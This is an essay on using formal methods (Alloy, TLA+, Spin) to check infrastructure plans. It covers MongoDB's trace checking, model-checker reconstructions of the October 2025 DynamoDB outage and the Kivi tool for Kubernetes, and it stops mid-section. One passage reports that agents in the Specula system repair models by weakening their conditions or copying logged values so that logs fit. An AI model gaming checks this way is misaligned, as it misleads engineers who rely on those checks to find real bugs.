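Newcombe compared Alloy and TLA+ before Alloy 6 was released. He wrote the same concurrent algorithm in both languages, and both could handle it. But *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that he found no practical way to represent richer data in Alloy, such as a sequence of nested records that grows and shrinks. Several of Amazon's later specifications would have been infeasible in Alloy. He suspected the cause was the Analyzer's search method, not the ideas behind the language. Alloy 6's temporal operators make it easier to describe change, but they don't address his complaint.

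Alloy is better suited to questions about structure. Zave would have had to write a separate C program to check in Spin that Chord's members form a single ordered ring, because Spin's language, Promela, can't express properties of graphs. The definition takes a few lines in Alloy. In *Comparisons of Alloy and Spin*, Zave calls it surprising that Alloy may be better than model checking for verifying some network protocols.

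Access rules can be checked in a similar way. Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford modelled five web security mechanisms, including one meant to stop a malicious site from sending requests in a user's name. They wrote a shared library of 2,000 lines, and each mechanism then needed only 20 to 214 more. The Analyzer confirmed two known vulnerabilities and found three new ones, all within two minutes and a scope of 8. In work closer to daily operations, a University of Washington team used Alloy to check the safety case for a neutron radiotherapy installation. They found several safety-critical flaws in the latest control software and corrected them before deployment.

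For an infrastructure plan, this suggests using Alloy to check who can reach what after each change, and TLA+ to check how the changes interleave with crashes and other people's work.

### Language models writing and repairing Alloy

An agent could write both the plan and the Alloy model. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested two language models on 11 textbook properties, such as "no element is related to itself". It asked for 20 different formulas for each property, and the Analyzer compared every answer with a correct reference formula.

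| Language model | Correct | Didn't compile | Compiled but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 107 of 220 | 57 | 56 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 158 of 220 | 35 | 27 |

Producing 20 different versions of a formula is harder than producing one, and both language models produced at least one correct formula for every property. Both models are also old by now, so the totals are weak evidence of what current models can do. Hong and colleagues could detect the errors in the last column only because they already had a correct formula. A team checking a new plan doesn't have one, and this problem will remain when the models improve.

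Examples can partly fill that gap. Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 to turn requirements in English into test cases, small arrangements that a correct specification should accept or reject. With sample test cases in the prompt, 247 of 258 were valid, at a total cost of $3.56, compared with only 118 without samples. They then ran the tests against the students' wrong specifications. On average, one accepting and one rejecting test per requirement missed 38% of them, and five of each missed 6.4%.

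GPT-5's mistakes clustered where the English was ambiguous. Over three runs, 14 of its tests contradicted the intended meaning, and nine of those came from the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". Like many of the students, GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but the word was meant to cover only those who teach a course together. If one language model writes both the specification and its tests, it could misread the requirement the same way twice, and the specification would pass. A person who looks at a few of the examples has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

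Language models have also done well at repairing faulty specifications. *Towards More Dependable Specifications* (Hasan, Alhanahnah and colleagues) compared methods on more than 1,900 of them. Combining an older tool, which locates the fault, with a language model, which rewrites the formula, repaired up to 85.5%. *An empirical evaluation of pre-trained large language models* (Alhanahnah, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to propose repairs and another to turn the Analyzer's reports into advice, and this pair outperformed the older tools. The instructions required every repaired specification to have at least one valid example, which rules out repairs that pass only because the facts contradict each other. But the Analyzer checks a repair against the assertions it is given, so it can't detect that an assertion is missing.

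## MongoDB: the cost of keeping a specification true to the code

A team that checks plans against a model of its cluster has to keep the model accurate as the cluster changes. Amazon's engineers admitted that they couldn't show their code matched their specifications. Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, three engineers at the database company MongoDB, tried to test whether the code for two of their products matched its specifications (*eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, 2020). They abandoned one attempt after ten weeks and finished the other in four.

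Both attempts compared the runs a model allows with the runs the code produces. In trace checking, engineers log each state change while the program runs, and a model checker tests whether the model allows the logged run. In test generation, the model checker lists the model's runs, and a program turns each one into a test of the code.

### Ten weeks of trace checking

The MongoDB server usually runs as three copies. One of them, the leader, accepts writes, and the others copy its log. A write is committed once a majority of the copies have it, and every copy has to learn how much of the log is committed. MongoDB already had a TLA+ model of this protocol. TLC had checked a safety property, that no committed write is ever lost, and a liveness property, that every copy eventually learns the newest commit.

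Jesse Davis and Judah Schvimer wanted to compare their models with logs from all the server's replication tests, and to repeat the comparison as the code changed. They started with this one model. They added logging to the server, wrote a script that merged the three logs into one sequence of states, and gave that sequence to TLC.

Adding the logging took four weeks. The server runs many threads, which use locks to avoid interfering with each other. To record a consistent snapshot, the logging code needed several locks at once, and taking them in the wrong order could deadlock the server. The code also had to log each change before any other copy could read it.

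The logs then failed to match the model, mostly because the model simplified the system. For example, the model allowed at most one leader at a time, whereas an old and a new leader can briefly coexist in the real system. Davis and Schvimer spent three weeks adding or changing 252 of the model's 345 lines. The extra detail raised the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and TLC's running time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes.

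MongoDB's team spent another three weeks using the script to work around other differences between the model and the code. For example, a new copy of the server fetches only recent log entries, but in the model it fetched all of them, so the script filled in the rest. The team worried that a mistake in the script could hide a real bug.

One disagreement did come from a fault in the server. The server counted a write as committed even if the majority included a new copy that was still loading its data and couldn't yet store the write durably. The engineers already knew about the fault and planned to fix it later. In a randomized test, it appeared four steps into the log and left more than 2,600 logged events unchecked, so they changed the test to avoid it.

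The MongoDB team checked logs from five handwritten tests and one randomized test, out of more than 400. Only one of the handwritten tests passed. The team stopped because they expected the next model to take nearly as much work as the first, since it had different variables and would need its own logging.

### Four weeks of test generation

Max Hirschhorn worked on a product that synchronised data between mobile devices and a central server. Devices could change data while offline, and merge rules later resolved any conflicts. The devices and the server had originally run the same C++ code, but MongoDB was rewriting the server in Go, and the C++ and Go versions had to resolve every conflict identically.

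Hirschhorn concentrated on the 21 rules for merging changes to lists, which took about 1,000 lines of C++. He translated them almost line by line into 795 lines of TLA+, in about 40 hours over two weeks. TLC checked each rule as he added it and caught several copying mistakes. It then crashed because the merge function never finished if one device swapped two list elements while another moved one. The C++ code had the same bug, which extensive randomized testing had missed, and MongoDB withdrew the swap operation.

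This failure to finish showed up without a liveness property because TLC got stuck computing a single step. An agent stuck in a retry loop would not crash TLC this way, so detecting the loop still requires a liveness property.

Hirschhorn spent two more weeks on a program that converted TLC's output into tests. With three devices each making one change to a three-element list, the model had 4,913 possible runs, and the program turned each one into a test. The merge rules contain 86 branches, points where the code can go one way or another. The 36 handwritten tests had covered 18 of them, and about 8 million randomized executions had covered 79. The generated tests covered all 86.

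Model checking found the only new bug, and the C++ code passed every generated test. The tests were still useful, because the model's invariant required only that all copies end up with the same data, and rules that emptied every list would have satisfied it.

The two projects don't compare the techniques fairly, because Hirschhorn had a small, self-contained function and wrote his model to mirror it. Davis and Schvimer had a server of several hundred thousand lines and a model that other engineers had written to explain a design. Davis and colleagues still recommend trace checking for systems that testers can't force to follow a chosen sequence of steps. Cloud infrastructure is usually such a system, since a customer can't control the order in which a provider completes simultaneous requests.

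### What has changed since

Five years later, Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, still thought trace checking worthwhile. If he started again, he would fix each disagreement between model and code as soon as it appeared. He would also model events that are easy to observe, such as network messages, rather than the server's internal state.

The tools have improved too. TLC can now infer values that are missing from a log, which might have saved Davis and Schvimer much of the month they spent on the locks. They knew of this option in 2020 but feared it would miss bugs. Davis also describes a team that, like him, started with a large existing C++ program, the Confidential Consortium Framework. After months of work, the team got its models and code to match and found some bugs in the process.

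MongoDB has retired the mobile product, so the four weeks of work on its model and tests could be useful for only a few years. The company has returned to test generation, this time for its storage engine. Slides by Demirbas describe a model of database transactions with a separate module for storage, which is enough on its own to test the storage code automatically. MongoDB is optimistic that language models could write the specifications once such a testing setup exists.

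*Specula* (2026) describes a system that already does much of this. Its agents write a model from existing code, add the logging, and repair the model when a log doesn't fit. But the agents tend to repair it by weakening its conditions or copying the logged values into it. Trace checking doesn't detect this, because a model that allows everything will accept any log. In the three-replica upgrade, for instance, an agent could make a rejected log fit by deleting the guard that prevents two upgrades at once. Specula therefore also checks whether the model allows steps that the code cannot take. *OmniLink* (2026), another trace-checking system, is likewise designed to allow for errors in the running program, its logging statements and the model.

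### Which costs come back with every plan

| Cost | MongoDB's experience | For infrastructure plans |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the language | No figure published | Once per person |
| Writing the model | 40 hours for 21 merge rules | Mostly once, if plans share a model of cloud operations |
| Choosing the level of detail | The existing model was too simple for trace checking | Partly with every plan |
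| Running the checker | 2 seconds, then 14 minutes | With every plan and every revision |
| Repairing the model | 3 weeks to add or change 252 lines | Whenever the cluster or the provider's behaviour changes |

Amazon's engineers took two to three weeks to learn TLA+. If a language model writes the TLA+, its users can skip some of that learning, but someone still has to be able to read the properties.

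A reusable model would describe what each cloud operation needs, what it changes and how it can fail. One entry might cover deleting a virtual machine, including the minutes when the deletion is still in progress. Each new plan would then add only its own steps and properties, such as "the customer database still exists". Brooker and Desai make a similar argument about specifications at AWS, where engineers spread the effort of writing one specification across design checks, monitoring, simulation and proofs.

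MongoDB's experience suggests that parts of one specification can't always be reused in another. Its replication and locking models described the same server but had no variables in common. Similarly, a library of virtual machine operations wouldn't help much with a plan to change network addresses. It would help most in a team whose agents keep proposing similar plans, such as routine server replacements.

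The right level of detail also depends on what the team is checking. When Terraform has to replace a server, by default it deletes the old one before creating the new one. A model that treats the replacement as a single step may be good enough for checking firewall rules, but it leaves out the time between deletion and creation, which matters when checking for downtime. MongoDB's single leader is the same kind of simplification. Adding detail everywhere can make checks too slow, as the jump from 2 seconds to 14 minutes shows. An operator can wait 14 minutes before a planned migration, but perhaps not during an outage.

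Customers can't add logging inside a cloud provider's software, so they can't repeat Davis and Schvimer's method exactly. They can record the requests they send and the responses they get, the kind of easily observed events Davis now recommends. They could also generate small tests from the model and run them in a spare account, for example by trying to delete a network that still contains a server. They would need to repeat some of these tests when the provider changes its service, and MongoDB's figures don't show how much work that would take.

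### What cheaper proofs change

Proving that code is correct used to take far more work than any of this. In the best-known example, the developers of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, proved in 2009 that the code does what its specification says. The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and general methods, while the top-level specification took about four person-months. Re-verifying the kernel after adding one feature took about another person-year, even though the feature affected less than 5% of the code.

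In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem published security proofs, written by the language model Claude, for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Until recently, such work needed years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 entry points, places where an existing test program feeds data into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the program cannot crash or misuse memory on inputs under 64 megabytes.

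These results are weaker evidence about the effort short specifications take than they first appear. Claude removed most of the labour of writing proofs, but model checking never required that labour, because TLC searches automatically once it has a finite model and a property. A team checking infrastructure plans still has to write the model and the properties and keep them accurate.

Writing formal models probably takes less work now, too. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) recount how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had Claude describe some existing software in the formal language Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. A language model that can do that should be able to draft a hundred lines of TLA+ for an upgrade in minutes.

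Choosing which properties to prove is a separate problem that the library proofs mostly avoided. "The program doesn't crash" is a sensible requirement for any library, and Claude could derive the formal statements from existing tests, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No existing test shows an agent which of two similar databases the company can do without. The proofs also rely on a precise description of the processor, and they leave out threads, dynamically linked code and faulty hardware. Cloud providers don't publish descriptions of their services that are as precise, and many cloud failures involve several things happening at once.

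Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that, in Google DeepMind's project on the messaging app Signal, agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. A proof checker can verify the proof automatically, but it does not check whether the 26,000 lines are correct. People still have to get those right, and they guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck.

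Cheap proofs could still help where model checking is limited to small cases, because a proof can cover an upgrade of any number of replicas. Agents can't yet produce such proofs reliably. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tested them on proving or refuting properties of TLA+ specifications of real systems. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded on 44.3% of the tasks within three attempts, at a total cost of $329. That is cheap enough to try on a plan that a team will reuse for years, but at that success rate, more than half of such plans would be left without a verdict.

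## The DynamoDB outage of October 2025, rebuilt in a model checker

MongoDB's engineers looked for places where their code and models disagreed, but Amazon's engineers found such a disagreement in DynamoDB only after it had led to a long outage on October 19 and 20, 2025. Ordinary software had written, carried out and deleted an infrastructure plan without anyone approving any step. An AI agent that carries out its own plans can fail in the same way. Within three weeks, two people outside Amazon had rebuilt the failure in model checkers.

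### How DynamoDB's DNS plans worked

DNS translates an endpoint, the name that a customer's program connects to, into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, so its DNS records change constantly.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes the two kinds of program that keep these records up to date. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers for each endpoint and the share of traffic each load balancer should get. A DNS Enactor carries out the plan by changing records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in separate groups of data centers, so plans still go through if one group fails.

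An Enactor picks up the latest plan and checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the endpoints one at a time, each in a transaction, which is a group of changes that either all succeed or all fail. Finally, it runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it just applied.

Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each plan becomes a new tree of DNS records, and a single record at the top, the alias, points to the active tree. Clean-up removes old trees, which would otherwise eventually use up the records that Route 53 allows. Each endpoint also has a lock, and an Enactor that fails to get it waits and tries again.

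### An old plan overwrites a new one

That night, one Enactor failed to get locks several times in a row and fell far behind. Howard used made-up plan numbers to explain what followed:

1. The slow Enactor checks that plan 110 is newer than the active plan, which it is.
2. While it waits for locks, the Planner writes many newer plans.
3. A fast Enactor applies plan 145 to every endpoint and starts its clean-up.
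4. The slow Enactor finally gets the lock for the main endpoint and replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
5. The fast Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old.

The endpoint now had no addresses. The slow Enactor had checked its plan correctly, but the result was out of date by the time it acted. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

New connections to DynamoDB in the region began failing at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records at 2:25. Customers could reconnect by 2:40, but services that depend on DynamoDB continued to have failures until 2:20 p.m. *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely, 2025) lists Amazon.com, Signal and Snapchat among the thousands of sites and apps that crashed or slowed down.

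### Younas's model in Spin

Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a simplified version from AWS's summary ten days after the outage. It has one Planner, which sends numbered plans through a channel, and two Enactors. Each Enactor repeats the same routine:

- note which plan is active
- if its own plan is newer and nobody has deleted it, make that plan active
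- delete plans much older than its own

The model has no locks, and each plan covers a single endpoint. It doesn't need a cause for the delay, because Spin's search includes the runs in which one Enactor stalls at the worst moment. Ordinary tests rarely produce such a run, and Howard said a unit test might run a million times without hitting it.

Younas first wrote a property specific to this outage, requiring that DNS still work whenever an Enactor has already applied a newer plan than the active one. Spin found a violation after storing 23,201 states. Spin normally stops at the first error, so the full model may have more states than that.

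In the counterexample, the fast Enactor applies plan 4 and begins its clean-up, which deletes plans 1 and 2 but leaves plan 3. The slow Enactor then makes plan 3 active. When the fast Enactor resumes cleaning up, it deletes plan 3 and DNS fails.

On rereading AWS's summary, Younas saw that a simpler invariant would do, that the active plan is never deleted:

□(current_plan > 0 → ¬plan_deleted[current_plan])

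This produced essentially the same counterexample. It is also the better property, because an engineer could have written it without knowing how the outage happened.

### The step that was too large

In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) first asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+. The translation made each Enactor's entire routine a single step, so no Enactor could act while another was partway through, and the race could not occur. Demirbas noticed this and split the routine into three steps (receive a plan, apply it, clean up), and the race appeared.

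Splitting the steps matters because it greatly increases the number of possible orders. Two Enactors have 2 possible orders if they take one step each and 20 if they take three. For AWS's three Enactors, the number rises from 6 to 1,680.

Demirbas describes the resulting counterexample without plan numbers. If the plans are numbered from 1 and clean-up deletes any plan at least two versions old, it looks like this:

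| What happens | Active plan | Deleted plans |
|---|---|---|
| The Planner issues plans 1, 2 and 3 | none | none |
| Enactor 1 receives plan 1 and stalls | none | none |
| Enactor 2 receives and applies plan 2 | 2 | none |
| Enactor 2 cleans up, but nothing is old enough | 2 | none |
| Enactor 2 receives and applies plan 3 | 3 | none |
| Enactor 1 applies plan 1 | 1 | none |
| Enactor 2 cleans up again | 1 | 1 |

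The last row violates the invariant. Demirbas's apply step checks whether the plan has been deleted, but not whether it is newer than the active plan. The missing check makes no difference here, because Enactor 1 received plan 1 before any plan was active, so a one-time check at that point would have passed.

If nobody had noticed the one-step translation, its pass would have been vacuous, because it left out the interleavings that could fail. TLC's report would not have revealed this. Intel's engineers looked for kinds of step that never occurred, but that check would have found nothing here, because the Planner still issues plans and the Enactors still apply and delete them in the one-step model.

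A more revealing test is to remove a safeguard on purpose and see whether the model still passes. Because the Enactors in the one-step model take plans from the queue in order and each finishes before the next begins, an old plan can never overwrite a newer one, even if no Enactor checks a plan's age. The model would pass with or without the freshness check, so a reviewer would know that it doesn't test that safeguard.

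For an agent's plan, a cautious rule is to model each call to the cloud provider as its own step. A slow operation needs two steps, one for the request and one for its completion, because other people and programs can act in between. This produces more states to check, but merging steps is safe only if something in the real system prevents interference between them. Terraform's check for a stale plan, for instance, doesn't stop another agent from changing resources directly through the cloud provider while `apply` is running.

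Demirbas caught the error because he knew there was a race. A reviewer of a new plan has no known failure to look for, so they would more easily accept a passing check on a machine-written model. Measuring how often language models make this mistake takes a benchmark, because one translation can't show it.

### The atomic fix and its cost

Younas repaired his model by making the problematic statements atomic, so that no other process can act between them. Someone still has to build that requirement into the software, for example with a lock. ChatGPT's translation had made much the same change by accident, so it misdescribed the software that already existed.

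Only the freshness check and the switch to the new plan need to happen together as one atomic step. If they do, the active plan's number can never go down. An Enactor that has applied plan 145 deletes only older plans, and by then the active plan is 145 or newer, so the clean-up can't delete the active plan however late it runs. This argument fails if an operator rolls back to a much older plan. To cover that case, the clean-up would also have to confirm, as part of the deletion, that the plan isn't active.

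Demirbas thinks the Enactor's work was split up for performance, since separate steps let Enactors work in parallel and avoid long waits for slow changes. But Howard said the number of updates the Enactors complete matters little to DynamoDB, because all three do the same work and AWS runs three only so that one can always make progress.

Speed does matter for urgent changes, such as moving traffic away from a failing data center. If an Enactor locked every endpoint until it had applied a whole plan, other Enactors, even those with urgent plans, would have to wait for it to finish or, if it crashed, for its lock to expire. Howard's team knew it could extend locks across endpoints but chose not to because the system was already complex.

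A fix with less overhead is to repeat the freshness check inside each endpoint's transaction. The existing locks work in a similar way. Every transaction begins by deleting the lock record exactly as the Enactor last read it, and if the record has changed, the whole transaction fails. A record holding the active plan's number could protect against old plans in the same way. This would add one record to each update, and an Enactor would sometimes have to abandon a plan partway through.

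It would also have helped if the Planner had written fewer plans. Howard said that the race would then never have surfaced. Most new plans dealt with added capacity or routine shifts in traffic, changes that could have taken hours without harm. AWS had a fix ready by October 22 and running in every region by October 28.

### Why the system did not recover

According to AWS's summary, deleting the active plan left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply later plans. Otherwise, the race should have caused only a brief outage, because the Planner was still writing plans and the next one should have given the endpoint working addresses again.

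Howard traced this to a recovery feature. Whenever an Enactor switches plans, the same transaction updates a rollback record to point to the previously active plan. But that plan no longer existed, and the code couldn't handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing, so every update failed, whichever Enactor attempted it.

So there were two failures. The deletion violated a safety property, that the active plan is never deleted. The blocked updates violated a liveness property, that an empty endpoint eventually gets addresses again:

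□(endpoint is empty → ◇ endpoint has addresses)

Engineers had to repair it. According to Gergely, they stopped the automation, deleted the broken alias and created a new one that pointed to a backup tree. They had never needed to overwrite these records by hand before, and many of their recovery tools relied on the Enactor.

Neither outside model would have exposed this second failure, because Younas and Demirbas checked only safety properties and in both models the next plan replaces the deleted one. Adding the liveness property to Younas's model could produce a misleading counterexample. His Planner stops after a fixed number of plans, so Spin could report a run in which an Enactor deletes the last active plan and no other plan follows. That run would violate the property because of the model's limit on plans, not because of AWS's rollback record.

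To find the real failure, the model would need to include the rollback record and how the code handles a missing plan. A design document might well leave out the missing-plan handling. Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that straightforward code would have copied the dead reference into the rollback record and continued. It also points out that, if AWS's explanation is right, an operator who accidentally deleted the active plan's record would have caused the same lasting outage.

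This suggests a useful check without a race. The model needs only one Enactor, a step in which the active plan disappears for any reason, and the property that the endpoint recovers. Someone checking an agent's plan could likewise remove a resource it depends on and check that the plan still finishes or alerts a person.

### The later collapse in EC2

EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, had trouble for hours after DynamoDB recovered. The physical servers that host the virtual machines are managed by a program called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM). It holds a lease on each server, which is a temporary claim that it has to keep renewing. EC2 can't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. Renewing a lease depends on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage.

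At 2:25 a.m., DWFM began setting up new leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting some of DWFM's machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were in place by 5:28.

This was a metastable failure, a kind that Newcombe and colleagues could not usefully model. Whether one happens depends on quantities that Younas's and Demirbas's models leave out. Suppose DWFM can handle 100 leases a second and each attempt times out after 60 seconds. If 5,000 servers need leases, it finishes in 50 seconds. If 60,000 need them, the first 6,000 succeed and the other 54,000 attempts time out and rejoin the queue. If DWFM processes the expired attempts first, that takes nine minutes,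 by which time the new attempts have expired too.

An engineer could add a timeout step to an ordinary model, but the model would still have no rates or durations, so the checker would give the same answer for 5,000 servers as for 60,000. Without a fairness assumption, it would find an endless series of timeouts even with a single server. If the engineer assumed strong fairness on successful attempts, it would instead report that every server eventually gets a lease.

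*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of model. In its main example, a server can handle 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Clients give up on a request after 9 seconds and retry up to three times. In a simulation, demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after demand returned to normal.

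The model tracks how many requests are at the server and how many are waiting to be retried, and assigns a rate to each possible change. It uses these rates to predict how long recovery will take. Limiting arrivals to 8 requests a second lets the server recover quickly, much as limiting incoming work helped DWFM.

The predictions are accurate only after the researchers adjust the model to match short simulations. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines such models with simulators and with programs that imitate the real service.

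### Hindsight, and a design that was correct

Younas and Demirbas both modelled the clean-up, used two Enactors and let one fall behind because AWS had already published what went wrong. Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. Their models show that a small specification can reproduce the race, but not that an engineer would have written that specification before the outage. Amazon had modelled other parts of DynamoDB in TLA+ but not its DNS automation.

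In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* (2025), a thread on the TLA+ mailing list, Felipe Carvalho argued that finding this race didn't even require TLA+. He thought people had overlooked it because checking the records and then updating them in a separate step had worked for so long.

Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* tried to find the hazard without hindsight by asking how each action could cause harm if taken, omitted or mistimed. The resulting table includes deleting an active plan. The author estimates that the analysis might take two hours, but skipped lines of inquiry known to lead elsewhere. A table like this can supply the invariant, and a model checker can then search for a sequence of steps that violates it.

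But even checking a model written when Amazon designed the system would probably not have revealed this race. After the outage, Howard's team built its own TLA+ model with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, and found that the original design was correct. Small changes to the code over the years had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) also concludes that a check at design time would have passed.

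The team then had Amazon Q compare the model with the code that had been running that day. It found the differences that caused the race. After the engineers fixed them, a second comparison helped convince the team that it was safe to turn the automation back on. Amazon Q also flagged harmless simplifications, such as the model using a fixed list of plans when the real Planner keeps writing new ones, so the engineers still had to decide which differences mattered.

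## Kivi: finding Kubernetes configurations that never settle

Unlike DynamoDB's three Enactors, which were copies of one program, Kubernetes runs many different programs, called controllers, with different goals. Each controller repeatedly compares the cluster with the state it should maintain and changes whatever doesn't match. One keeps the right number of copies of an application running, another picks a machine for each copy, and a third adds copies when load rises. They all change the same cluster, and nothing checks that their goals are compatible, so settings that look sensible individually can make controllers undo each other's work forever.

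Liu, Lim and colleagues (2024) present *Kivi*, a tool that uses the model checker Spin to search for such settings. They first collected 16 failure cases from public incident reports, conference talks and the Kubernetes documentation. In each case, settings conflicted with each other or with an event such as maintenance.

### A loop between three controllers

One case involves five machines and an application with ten pods. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, in this case one copy of the application. Four of the machines are "spot" machines, which cloud providers rent out cheaply but can take back at short notice. The fifth is an ordinary "on-demand" machine. The configuration has two rules for spreading the pods:

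- the numbers of pods on any two machines differ by at most one
- the numbers of pods on spot machines and on on-demand machines differ by at most one

The first rule limits the damage if one machine fails, and the second limits it if the provider takes back all the spot machines. But no placement satisfies both, because the first requires two pods on every machine and the second requires five on the single on-demand machine.

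Both rules are soft, so the scheduler, which chooses a machine for each new pod, places all ten pods anyway. The cluster also runs the descheduler, an optional controller that evicts badly placed pods. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it relies on the scheduler to place their replacements. In this cluster, the descheduler enforces the spreading rules even though they are soft.

The same conflict arises with two spot machines, one on-demand machine and six pods, where the loop is easier to follow:

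| What happens | Spot 1 | Spot 2 | On-demand | Broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scheduler places six pods | 2 | 2 | 2 | Second (4 on spot, 2 on on-demand) |
| The descheduler evicts a pod from spot 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | None |
| The deployment controller creates a replacement, which waits for a machine | 1 | 2 | 2 | None |
| The scheduler places it on spot 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Second |

The last row is the same as the first, so the cycle can repeat forever. Placing the replacement on the on-demand machine would break the first rule, because that machine would then have three pods while spot 1 had only one. Five pods can satisfy both rules, but the deployment controller always adds a sixth.

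Liu and colleagues call this behavior oscillation and class it as a liveness failure. It violates ◇□(no evictions), the property that evictions eventually stop for good. Checking an availability invariant could miss the problem, because every row of the table has at least five pods.

RamaKasturi (2021) reported a similar loop in OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes, where the descheduler kept evicting duplicate pods and Kubernetes kept recreating them. Dame (2021) asked for an option to evict pods that break soft spreading rules, and Red Hat added it. An agent could therefore create the conditions for the five-machine loop by choosing that standard option.

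### How Kivi builds the model

Users give Kivi the cluster's ordinary configuration files, the events that may occur, and properties chosen from a library. Kivi inserts these into templates that Liu and colleagues wrote by hand, and passes the resulting model to Spin.

Kivi models each kind of controller as a Spin process, along with each kind of event, such as a machine failure, a change in CPU load or a user scaling an application. It models pods, machines and deployments as shared variables that all the processes can read and change. Controllers trigger each other through queues. For example, when the deployment controller creates a pod, it adds the pod to the scheduler's queue.

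Spin explores the possible orders by following one run as far as it can, then backing up and trying a different choice. This way it covers cases where a machine fails before, between or after the controllers' actions. Pods also have intermediate states such as "pending", so another controller can act while a pod is still starting.

The templates cover six controllers and six kinds of event in about 2,450 lines. Liu and colleagues modelled four of the controllers from their source code, reducing the scheduler from 3,826 lines to 783.

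Kivi has a simple clock, although Lamport considers clocks rarely worth modelling. The autoscaler, which adjusts the number of pods to the load, runs every 15 seconds by default. Without a clock, Spin would report failures in which the autoscaler reacts impossibly fast. Each process therefore records when it last ran and can't run again until its interval has passed. This also reduces the number of orders in which processes can run, so Spin has fewer to explore.

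Several other simplifications keep the search manageable:

- Spin tracks only values that can change, such as a pod's status and location. Fixed settings, such as machine labels, stay outside the stored state.
- One process represents all copies of a controller. In a real cluster every machine runs its own kubelet, the program that starts and stops pods there, but the model has only one.
- A controller runs only when something relevant to it has changed, and the model merges several changes in a row into one.
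- Each pass through a controller's routine is a single atomic step.

The atomic steps carry the same risk as ChatGPT's one-step translation of DynamoDB's Enactor. Liu and colleagues justify them by noting that a pass takes very little time, but acknowledge that Kivi can miss failures within a pass. Kivi still finds the eviction loop because the loop consists of complete passes by different controllers.

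Kivi also simplifies the liveness check. Spin normally searches for a loop in which every variable returns to an earlier value, which is often slow. Kivi tracks only a few relevant variables and reports oscillation when, for example, eviction and creation alternate three times in a row. This is a safety property, so checking it needs no fairness assumption. It can raise a false alarm if the cluster would have settled after the third round. Liu and colleagues think users should be told about three repetitions anyway, which seems right for an agent's plan that nobody has approved yet.

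### When a small cluster is enough

Real clusters can have hundreds of machines, and many grow and shrink automatically, so Kivi has to check a range of sizes. It starts with one machine and one pod and works upward until it finds a violation or reaches a limit. In the evaluation, the limit was six machines of each type and six pods per machine. With two types of machine and one type of pod, that gives 1,764 clusters to check. A third type of machine would raise the number to 18,522.

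Kivi tries every combination because a conflict can disappear and then return as a cluster grows. In the three-machine example, six or eight pods can't satisfy both rules, but seven can, with three on the on-demand machine and two on each spot machine.

A pass on small clusters guarantees a pass on a large one only if any settings that fail on the large cluster also fail on some cluster within the size limit. This is the small-scope hypothesis again, and Liu and colleagues offer evidence for it but no proof. They argue that most of the complexity lies in the templates and rules, which stay the same as the cluster grows. Five hundred machines of one type, for example, share one template. In the eight failures they tested, the smallest failing cluster had at most three machines and three pods per machine. They doubled both numbers to set the limit.

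The hypothesis can fail when a problem depends on a proportion or an absolute amount. Operators who would immediately notice one failed machine in a cluster of three may miss it in a cluster of fifty, so a slow fault can keep spreading. An application may also crash only when it receives more than a certain number of requests.

Some placement rules could also make the search much harder. Kubernetes lets a pod require or avoid machines that already run certain other pods. *Pod-Deployability in Kubernetes with Inter-Pod Affinity Constraints is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) shows that deciding whether pods can be deployed under such rules is PSPACE-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of a PSPACE-complete problem quickly. Kivi's scheduler template leaves these rules out.

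### Eight failures and two faults in the descheduler

Liu and colleagues tested Kivi on eight of their 16 cases, chosen to cover every category of cause and property:

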